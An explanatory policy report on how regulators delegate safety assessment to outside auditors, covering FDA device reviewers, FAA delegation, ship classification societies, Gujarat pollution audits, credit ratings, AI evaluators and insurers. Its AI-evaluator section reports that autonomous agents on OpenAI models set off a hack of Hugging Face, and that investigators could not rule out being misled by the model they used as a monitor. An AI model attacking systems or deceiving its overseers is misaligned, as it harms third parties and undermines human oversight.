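Most medical devices that the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since 1997 the makers of many lower-risk devices have been able to send their applications to an accredited private reviewer first. The programme excludes the highest-risk devices, devices with no equivalent on the market, permanent implants and anything that keeps a patient alive.

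For a new thermometer, the reviewer compares the design with an older one, checks the accuracy tests against the relevant standard and asks the maker for any missing information. It then sends the FDA the whole file, a written review and a recommendation. The FDA has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for answers to its questions.

FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers this route, and FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers applications that go straight to the agency. Fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, is the latest year for which most applications have a decision.

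| Fiscal year 2025 | Through an outside reviewer | Directly to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 67 | 3,867 |
| Average days from start to decision | 141 | 141 |
| Average days with the FDA | 41 | 76 |
| Average further rounds of questions from the FDA | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Outside reviewers handled only 1.7 per cent of applications, down from a peak of 9.3 per cent in 2008. On average, makers who used them did not get a decision sooner. The FDA held each file for a little over half as long, but the outside review took up the time saved. Results for fiscal year 2026 look much better, at 106 days in total, but only 28 of that year's 43 applications had a decision by the end of March, and the total will probably rise as slower applications are decided.

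For years the main complaint about the programme was that FDA staff repeated the outside reviewer's work. The performance report doesn't show how often this happens. The closest measure is how often the FDA asks for more information, which it did 64 times for the 233 files it finished between October 2022 and March 2026, or 0.27 times per file. The rate rose slightly from 2023 to 2025. This measure is imperfect because a single question doesn't amount to a second review, and FDA staff could redo a whole review without asking anything.

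Outside reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 files. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine, and companies withdrew most of the rest. The FDA therefore refused 4.2 per cent of the files it decided, the same as the rate for direct applications over roughly the same period. We might expect a lower refusal rate if outside reviewers were filtering out weak applications, but the two routes handle different mixes of devices, and the figures leave out any application that a reviewer persuaded a company to drop.

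The FDA can also withdraw a reviewer's accreditation, as it did in August 2021 with a firm that had misrepresented the identity and qualifications of the person who signed off its reviews. Clearance generally doesn't protect a thermometer's maker from being sued if the thermometer turns out to be faulty.

### Approved units inside aircraft manufacturers

The FAA, which certifies American aircraft, delegates work to the manufacturers. An approved manufacturer sets up an organization designation authorization (ODA) unit, whose members check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they answer to the FAA for this work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains in *Organization Designation Authorization*.

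Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit an existing airliner with new seats and new software that can move the tailplane automatically. It first agrees with the FAA which rules apply and how it will show that it meets them. The seats must protect a dummy in a crash test at a set deceleration, and their cushions must pass a burn test. A member of the unit can watch these tests and sign that the seats comply.

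Software assessment is harder to delegate. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, inquiries raised concerns about how much certification work the FAA had left to manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In 2020, Congress limited what the FAA may delegate when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Under the U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* section, the FAA must first review and validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors, such as that pilots will recognize a fault within a few seconds. Only then may it let the unit decide whether the software complies or review the analysis of what would happen if it failed. The FAA can skip this check if it considers the task routine.

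The unit sends its results to the FAA, which reviews them and approves the new design only if it agrees with them. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time for any reason it thinks appropriate. It can also reconsider any decision the unit has made, and must change or reverse one it finds unreasonable.

The 2020 law also gave the FAA more control over who works in these units. Since 2022 it has had to approve each new member of a design unit within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. The FAA's current order on delegation, in force since 30 March 2026, bans interference with unit members. It also explicitly allows them to speak to the FAA, as PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook* notes. Another notice from that month requires manufacturers to give unit members ethics training.

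Under the old order, FAA staff audited each unit on a fixed schedule. FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that they now plan their checks by risk, over a period of one to four years. For each kind of task, the FAA combines the severity of a possible failure with its likelihood, which it estimates from the number of known problems the unit hasn't yet fixed. This directs inspectors to units with known problems, but a unit can have few known problems because nobody has looked hard enough, and it would then get fewer checks.

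After an accident, victims can sue the manufacturer but will find it hard to sue the government. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over the FAA's policy of spot-checking manufacturers' work instead of inspecting all of it.

### Surveyors acting for a flag state

Liberia is responsible for certifying that cargo ships flying its flag meet the safety treaties that governments negotiate at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, even if the ships never visit Liberia. Like most flag states, it authorizes classification societies to do much of the work. These are private bodies, such as DNV and Lloyd's Register, with surveyors in ports around the world.

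The classification society checks the drawings, follows the construction and surveys the finished ship every year, with a much more thorough survey about every five years. It issues safety certificates on behalf of the flag state. Societies also write many of the rules. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, requires a ship's structure and machinery to meet the rules of a society that the flag state recognizes, so the same organization may decide how thick a steel plate must be and also measure the plate.

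SOLAS makes the flag state guarantee that the survey is complete. People who suffer losses have often found it hard to recover money from the classification society that did the survey. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost on a ship that its surveyor had allowed to sail. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice was more open to such claims, holding that working for a flag state did not in itself give a society immunity from a lawsuit by victims of a ferry disaster.

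### How ports grade the societies

A ship also faces inspectors who had no part in certifying it. Under the Paris MoU, Canada and most European coastal states agree to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. In 688 of them, inspectors detained the ship until its crew or owner fixed the faults. Inspectors count a detention against the classification society only if the society was responsible for a serious fault, such as corrosion that a surveyor should have noticed. They did so for roughly one detention in seven.

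The Paris MoU grades each society on three years of results. Its formula tolerates a rate of 2 per cent and makes an allowance for bad luck. A society whose ships have had *N* inspections gets a low grade if the detentions held against it exceed

*0.02N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × N)*

| Society | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions held against it | Rate | Limit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
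| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 144 | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 399 | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | 21 | Medium |
| Isthmus Bureau of Shipping | 214 | 7 | 3.3% | 8 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 10 | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | 5 | Low |

The worst rate in the table is about 70 times the best, although all these societies certify ships under the same treaties. Some of the gap may come from the ships, since a society with an old, badly kept fleet will have more detentions even if its surveyors are good. Inspectors also visit risky ships more often, so the inspected ships aren't a random sample.

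The grades are lenient. The average rate in 2025 was 0.43 per cent, less than a quarter of the 2 per cent the formula allows. Isthmus's rate is well above 2 per cent, but it keeps its medium grade because it has had too few inspections to rule out chance. The Paris MoU reported a measurable decline in the quality of some societies in 2025 that had not yet changed the overall grades. It plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

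The societies' grades feed into each ship's risk profile, as IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* explains. A riskier ship can expect more inspections, so owners have some reason to avoid societies with poor records. The system can't cover ships that pass along the coast without calling at a port, and the Paris MoU warns of a rise in false flags and fraudulent certificates.

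The published figures on the FDA's outside reviewers mainly cover review speed and whether the agency agreed with the reviewers. In shipping, port inspectors examine ships some time after classification societies have surveyed them, which tests the societies' results. A similar check on medical device reviewers would count the recalls and injuries linked to the devices each reviewer had recommended.

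### Which tasks transfer well

A task is suitable for delegation if two competent people, working separately from the same instructions, would usually get the same answer. The regulator can then check the outside body's work by repeating a few cases. Suitable tasks include measuring the thickness of a ship's hull, burning a seat cushion under set conditions, and comparing a thermometer with a reference instrument.

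The assessment of novel hazards is much harder to delegate, because written standards seldom cover them. Someone has to judge whether the standard suits the product at all, and there may be no right answer to check that judgement against.

Three of the four systems treat novelty as a reason for more involvement by public bodies. The FDA has its own staff review devices with no equivalent, the FAA must check the assumptions behind critical features, and the EU can refer new implants to its expert panel. These limits on delegation are some evidence about where it goes wrong, since regulators and legislators set them after long experience and, for aircraft, after two crashes. But nobody has tested whether the limits are in the right places.

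Deciding how much risk to accept is different from estimating the risk. Suppose a new hip implant allows a smaller operation but wears out sooner than existing ones. An outside assessor can estimate how many patients will need a second operation, but whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much weight we give each harm and benefit. In the approval rule *p > H/(H + B)*, the assessor can estimate *p*, the probability that the product is safe, while the regulator or legislature should choose how to value the harm *H* and the benefit *B*. The EU instead lets the notified body judge whether an implant's benefits outweigh its risks, within the limits of the law and the panel's advice.

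Regulators also have good reason to delegate difficult work. A large classification society may know far more about an unfamiliar engine than a small flag state with a handful of engineers, and refusing its help would make the decision worse. The flag state can ask the society to identify the hazards and estimate their probability, and still make the final decision itself, provided it has someone who understands the society's analysis.

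The FAA decides whether a task is routine or novel, but it often has to rely on the manufacturer's account of what has changed. A manufacturer that describes new software as a small adjustment to an old system may get a lighter review without falsifying any tests. The regulator therefore needs to judge for itself what is new before it decides which tasks to delegate.

### What the regulator has to keep

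To supervise an outside assessor, a regulator needs people who could have done the assessment themselves. Without them, it can check only whether the assessor filled in the forms and followed its procedures. Haddon-Cave found this fault in audits of safety cases. An expert may notice that a test used too few samples or that the reviewer never asked about an obvious way for the device to fail.

The regulator also needs the evidence, because a summary will repeat any mistake the assessor made. The FDA gets the maker's file along with the outside reviewer's recommendation, so it can check the recommendation against the file. In the EU, national authorities read only a sample of the files that notified bodies have assessed, and a bad assessment outside the sample may go unnoticed until patients are hurt.

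A regulator needs both the power and the capacity to overrule the assessor. The FAA can legally end a manufacturer's delegation at any time, but if it doesn't have enough engineers to take over the work, doing so could stall every project the unit was handling. A national authority that shuts down a large notified body leaves hundreds of manufacturers looking for another. The assessor will know this, which makes the threat of removal less credible. Narrower sanctions, such as taking back one type of task or sending the next ten files to the regulator's own staff, are easier to use.

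### Savings, supervision and lost skill

Delegation saves the regulator money only if supervising the outside auditor costs less than doing the work itself. Suppose about 5 per cent of the files an auditor passes contain a serious mistake, and the regulator redoes a random sample of them. If the auditor passes 2,000 files a year, the regulator must redo 45 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If the auditor passes only 67 files, three of them with mistakes, the regulator must redo 36 for the same chance. The regulator avoids nearly all the assessment work with 2,000 files but less than half with 67, even before the cost of accrediting and training the auditor.

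The FDA's programme is in the second position. Two firms handled 65 of its 67 applications in fiscal year 2025. If staff time fell in proportion to the days that files spent at the FDA, outside review spared the agency less than 1 per cent of its work on 510(k) applications. That figure is probably too high, because it ignores the work of supervising the firms and because eligible devices tend to be simpler than the rest. A much larger programme might save the agency more work than supervision takes, but the FDA would have to trust the reviews enough not to repeat them.

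Supervising one organization can be cheaper than supervising many individuals. The aviation trade association NATA, in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), quotes the FAA making this argument for moving work from individual delegates to approved organizations. But a mistake in an organization's procedures can affect every decision it makes, not just one person's cases. The new FAA order that NATA describes also extends delegation beyond aircraft to the certification of pilots and mechanics.

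The risk that delegation will erode the regulator's own expertise is harder to estimate. Junior reviewers learn on routine files, which are also the best suited to delegation. If outside bodies take all of these files, new staff must start with the hardest cases, and the regulator may eventually have few people who have ever completed a routine review. Experienced staff may also leave for the outside bodies if the work or pay is better there.

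A regulator that delegates because it has too few engineers to review designs may also have too few to check other people's reviews. In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019), unions representing FAA staff recall asking managers why they wanted to expand delegation when flying had never been safer. The managers cited pressure from Congress, industry complaints that the FAA was holding up projects, and a lack of resources. The unions opposed the change and had an interest in keeping the work, but the answer about resources is worrying regardless of who reports it.

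There is little direct evidence that delegation weakens a regulator's skill. Shipping offers an indirect comparison, because flag states delegate widely and port inspectors publish their results. Over the three years to 2025, inspectors detained ships under the Norwegian flag in 1.3 per cent of inspections and ships under the Cameroonian flag in 32 per cent. A state can evidently delegate and still have a very good record. The gap might reflect how well each state supervises its classification societies, but owners of bad ships also look for undemanding flags, and the inspection figures can't separate the two effects.

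A regulator can maintain its expertise by keeping a fixed share of routine cases, chosen at random, for its own staff. Junior reviewers can learn from these cases, and the regulator can compare the outside bodies' decisions with its own on similar products. However, it loses part of the saving from delegating the work. EU national authorities can't do this for medical devices because they don't certify devices, so they have to learn from the files they sample and from colleagues in other countries who join their inspections of notified bodies.

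## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that relies on outside auditors has to decide who hires them. In most industries, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. It can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose a customer.

Suppose an honest report adds *r* to the chance of losing an account worth *V*. A false report escapes that loss but carries a chance *c* of detection, followed by a penalty *F*. The auditor gains by passing a bad client when

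*rV > cF*

If an honest report carries a 50 per cent chance of losing a $1 million account, honesty costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If a dishonest report has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, only a penalty above $10 million would outweigh that loss. A small auditing firm may not own $10 million. It is then "judgment proof" in Shavell's sense, and raising the fine beyond what it can pay does not deter it further.

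The penalty covers everything the auditor would lose, including its licence and any clients who want a credible certificate. Many auditors would report the fault whatever they stood to lose. But clients can look for auditors who wouldn't, or who sincerely take a more favourable view, so lenient firms can take business from strict ones without anybody lying.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid. The auditor visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases.

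The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

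The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, typically about 10 days later.
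- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. For soot and dust in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59 per cent over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

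The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by better firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for large breaches. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account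 for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a bundle, so nobody knows how much each one contributed, though there is some indirect evidence. Reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent repeat check at one of them. Higher pay probably did little by itself, because it paid auditors an extra 21,000 rupees an audit, while taking the measurements cost an auditor who had been skipping them about 26,000.

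Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts work better together, and the opening example shows why. If colleges repeat one audit in five, and a repeat always exposes a false report, the chance of detection rises from 5 to 24 per cent.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false pass | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | $500,000 | 5% | $10 million |
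| Client chooses, with repeat checks | $500,000 | 24% | $2.1 million |
| Regulator assigns the auditor | None | 5% | None |
| Regulator assigns, but client offers a $200,000 bribe | $200,000 | 5% | $4 million |
| The same bribe, with repeat checks | $200,000 | 24% | $830,000 |

Auditors who are assigned at random don't have to fear losing the client, but they can still take a bribe. Repeat checks make that riskier. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, and the auditors receive a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits under the statewide scheme.

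### Factory inspections

Big clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers to look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. One large auditing company had carried them out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

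| Difference between audits | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, rather than the brand | −0.6 |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The team is all women, rather than all men | +0.35 |
| The team is mixed, rather than all men | nearly +0.5 |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | +0.14 |

Teams with more experience also reported more violations, though each increase in experience added less than the last. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

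Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, so the results don't simply reflect bad factories choosing to pay. Unlike in Gujarat, nobody repeated the audits to check them, and a longer list of violations isn't necessarily more accurate. The effect of who pays is modest, at about 8 per cent. One reason may be that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, which left suppliers little chance to shop around for an auditor. All the audits came from a single company, so they don't show how a firm behaves when clients have picked it for its leniency.

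A count of violations may miss the worst cases. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and share them orally or in a separate email. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

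### Credit ratings before 2008

The usual defence of private auditors is that they have a reputation to protect. Langenbucher (2026) argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that an auditor with many clients would be foolish to risk them all for one, provided that outsiders can tell when an audit was bad and no single client pays so much that it outweighs the rest. This incentive also weakens when the auditor sells the same client consulting work.

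Credit-rating agencies grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank would take a package to a more compliant competitor if an agency's analyst thought it didn't deserve the top AAA grade. An agency that refused lost business straight away, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. Several laws also referred to the ratings, as Langenbucher notes, so their value to issuers didn't depend wholly on trust.

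The crash alone is imperfect evidence about conflicts of interest, because the agencies also made honest mistakes about how many home loans would default together. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide more direct evidence. The first compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency, and found that they differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The second found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them.

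Later reforms mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agency. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment upfront, so an agency loses less by giving a disappointing grade. The European Union required some rotation of agencies and made them liable for intentional or grossly negligent misconduct.

### Access and credits for AI evaluators

Third-party auditors of AI models are usually called evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries them out.

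Several leading evaluators are non-profits, and some of them risk losing access to models rather than a fee. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It raised $71 million from donors in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. But METR relies on the companies for access to their models and uses free credits heavily to run them. For such an evaluator, *V* is mostly the value of future access.

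El Destape also reports criticism of METR's personal ties. Some of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors around Anthropic. Any evaluator would find it hard to avoid such ties entirely, since few people have worked on frontier models outside these companies.

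In its most demanding job so far, METR depended heavily on the company whose models it was investigating. In 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). They also used one of OpenAI's models to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model reading the messages had misled them.

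OpenAI did cooperate. Reuters reports that the visit grew from two days to six, and that OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts after the researchers pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood praised the access and stood by their findings. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

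Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This doesn't show that METR has softened a conclusion, and its openness about the pressure counts in its favour. But nobody has measured the effect of this pressure, because AI has had no repeat checks like those in Gujarat.

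Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff will tell them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

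### The right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon called for "editorial independence" too. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It says evaluators it has already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI says it doesn't want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

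The companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to a rival. Some details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals if made public. But readers sometimes can't judge the risk without the information a company most wants to protect. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for full editorial control, the same access as a company's own safety staff, and protection from retaliation.

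For its Frontier Risk Report, METR kept control of the conclusions but let each company decide which of its non-public evidence the report could disclose. Readers might therefore have to take an unwelcome conclusion partly on trust. An investor writing in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the published version should give the reasons and note any serious disagreement.

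One precaution under discussion is for the companies to prevent leaks by barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would worsen the conflict of interest, because the evaluator would have only one client and *V* would be everything it earns from such work.

### Changing the incentives

Having the state assign auditors addresses the problem most directly, because it brings *r* close to zero. An expert panel that advised California's governor in 2026 recommended that the state consider this, CalMatters reports. Officials might favour friendly auditors or send one who doesn't understand the model. A random draw among qualified firms deals with the favouritism, and with Gujarat's software neither the auditors nor the regulator has any say. But a random draw can't create expertise, and only a handful of groups can currently assess a frontier model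 in depth. The law would also have to require developers to admit whichever auditor the state sent.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. A pool does little for independence if the developer still picks the evaluator, because the evaluator needs the developer to pick it again. The pool's main benefit may be paying enough for the work. In Gujarat, the market price of an audit didn't cover the cost of the measurements, and an evaluator that can't afford $400,000 in credits has to ask the company it is investigating for them.

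Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client, and so how much it can lose if the client drops it. The evidence for rotation is weaker. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were falsely passing 29 per cent of readings, perhaps because a reputation for leniency helped them win work at other plants. Short and colleagues' result for returning auditors suggests a modest gain from sending new auditors, but a new team needs time to learn the developer's systems.

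Liability raises *F*. Some legal scholars would make rating agencies pay for losses from bad ratings even when the agencies weren't careless. Langenbucher argues that this strict liability is unsuitable for AI auditors. She would rather have them accredited under independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies, and required to disclose their testing methods. The threat of lawsuits might also lead a cautious evaluator to decline the riskiest models, which most need examining.

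Repeat checks and freedom to publish raise *c*, but, like delegation, they work best where honest assessors would usually agree. AI tests are less dependable than chimney readings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the test's particular settings. Repeat checks should therefore start with narrow questions, such as whether a particular model with particular tools can break into a particular practice network.

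Of all these, the combination used in Gujarat has by far the best evidence. It joins random assignment of auditors with a fee that covers the work, repeat checks and pay for accuracy. A regulator could start by copying it for the AI tests that are easiest to repeat.

### The case against an auditor market

Many proposals for AI rely on competition instead. The state would set safety goals and license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers would choose among them. California has legislated for such bodies in SB 813. Supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their tests. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind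 AI debate* that laws that only require developers to disclose their safety measures leave developers to evaluate themselves.

Scholl expects IVOs to compete by lowering their standards, as credit rating agencies did. A developer will prefer the quickest and cheapest IVO, so each IVO will apply the least demanding rules the state allows. Customers won't necessarily object. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because a fire could destroy their own property, but much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people who never bought the product. If failures take years to appear, the threat of losing a licence is too distant to make IVOs stricter. Scholl concedes that assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from shopping around, but he argues that it would also end the competition that was supposed to improve the tests.

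Gujarat is a good counterexample to that last point. Its auditors couldn't compete for plants, but in the second year they competed for pay based on accuracy, and their reports seem to have improved. A state could similarly assign AI developers to IVOs at random and give more work to the IVOs whose findings held up best. But accuracy is hard to measure when the harm is rare. An IVO that passes ten dangerous models may keep a clean record for years, and a state that rewarded it for that record would be rewarding luck. The state would have to judge IVOs on things it can check sooner, such as whether they find faults it has planted in a test model.

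### Insurers with their own money at risk

Another proposal is to have insurers judge safety, since they pay when they are wrong. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) republished, argues for compulsory liability insurance in place of auditors that developers select and pay. An insurer that approves an unsafe model has to pay the claims, and nobody needs to prove that its inspection was dishonest. LawAI adds in its comments on a California policy group's draft report (LawAI, 2025) that liability rises automatically with the risk.

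The argument is strong for accidents that are fairly likely. Suppose an insurer has a 50 per cent chance of losing a $1 million account if it insists on an expensive safeguard. If going without the safeguard raises the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 0.1 to 1 per cent, leniency costs the insurer an average of $4.5 million a year, far more than the $500,000 it would lose on average by insisting. For a rarer disaster, where the chance rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent, leniency costs only $45,000 and the insurer does better not to insist. A larger disaster wouldn't change this, because an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, just as a company can't lose more than its assets.

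An insurer could charge more for the extra risk instead of requiring the safeguard, and the higher premium would give the developer a reason to be careful. But to set that premium, the insurer has to know how likely a catastrophe is, and there are no past claims for one that has never happened. More common risks are also proving difficult to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* reports that large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents.

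Supporters can answer that a legal duty to insure would let insurers demand the access they now lack. Insurers could then hire their own evaluators, who would work for a client that loses money when a report is too favorable. Start-ups are already trying to help insurers price AI risks, but an employee of one, writing for LawAI, leaves open whether outside verification will turn into box-ticking and whether insurers will reduce harm or just shield their customers from liability.

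Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for the disasters that private insurers can't price. Developers whose models exceed a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, and independent experts would help model the risk. The programme would compensate victims who might otherwise get nothing, but no private insurer would have its own capital at stake. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power. If the fee depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for training runs that used equal computing power.

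## How disagreements about a safety finding are settled

Some developers will dispute an auditor's findings, no matter who chooses the auditor. Regulators, their own staff and the public can also disagree about whether a product is safe enough. The best way to settle a dispute depends on what it is about.

A measurement or a document can answer a question of fact, such as whether a wall held back a fire for 60 minutes. A question of method is whether a test is a good guide to the real danger. Competent experts can disagree about that, though another test may bring them closer to agreement. A question of acceptable risk can remain even when everyone agrees about the evidence.

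| Who disagrees | Typical dispute | Kind of question | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and auditor | Did the auditor measure the emissions correctly? | Mostly fact | The auditor's appeal procedure, or a court |
| Developer and regulator | Does the trial show that the drug works, and is that worth the side effects? | Method and acceptable risk | Senior officials, then a court |
| Auditor and regulator | Is a new thermometer similar enough to an old one? | Mostly method | The regulator |
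| Regulator's staff and managers | Does a newly found geological fault undermine a reactor's earthquake analysis? | Mostly method | Managers, sometimes after advice from a panel |
| Outsiders and regulator | Should this reactor run near our town? | Acceptable risk | A tribunal or court |

People often have to present one kind of dispute as another. For example, someone who thinks no reactor is safe enough to live beside will not win with that argument at a licensing hearing, so they look for a fault in the pumps instead.

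### Appeals against a refusal

When the FDA turns down a new drug, the company can ask the next level of management to reconsider the scientific or medical disagreement. The FDA calls this formal dispute resolution and promises to respond within 30 days for most drugs. If the company also asks for a meeting, the agency holds it within 30 days and replies within 30 more, according to RAPS. Only agency officials decide these appeals. They can consult outside experts or members of an advisory committee, and the last appeal goes to the commissioner's office, as Pelham reported for FDAnews.

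The FDA's drug centre reviewed 140 of these appeals between 2003 and 2014, about 12 a year, and granted 23 (16 per cent). Torrente and Kaur (2018), in *Formal Dispute Resolution*, argue that a denial can still help the company. They write for a law firm that advises companies on such appeals, but RAPS also reports that the FDA often suggests another way forward in its denial letters. The 16 per cent therefore probably understates how often appeals help companies. It doesn't show whether managers side too readily with their staff, since nobody knows how many of the 140 original decisions were wrong.

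Advisory committees give the FDA an outside view before it decides, but their votes don't bind it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found in 2019 that the agency went against its drug committees' advice 22 per cent of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually by being more restrictive than the committee.

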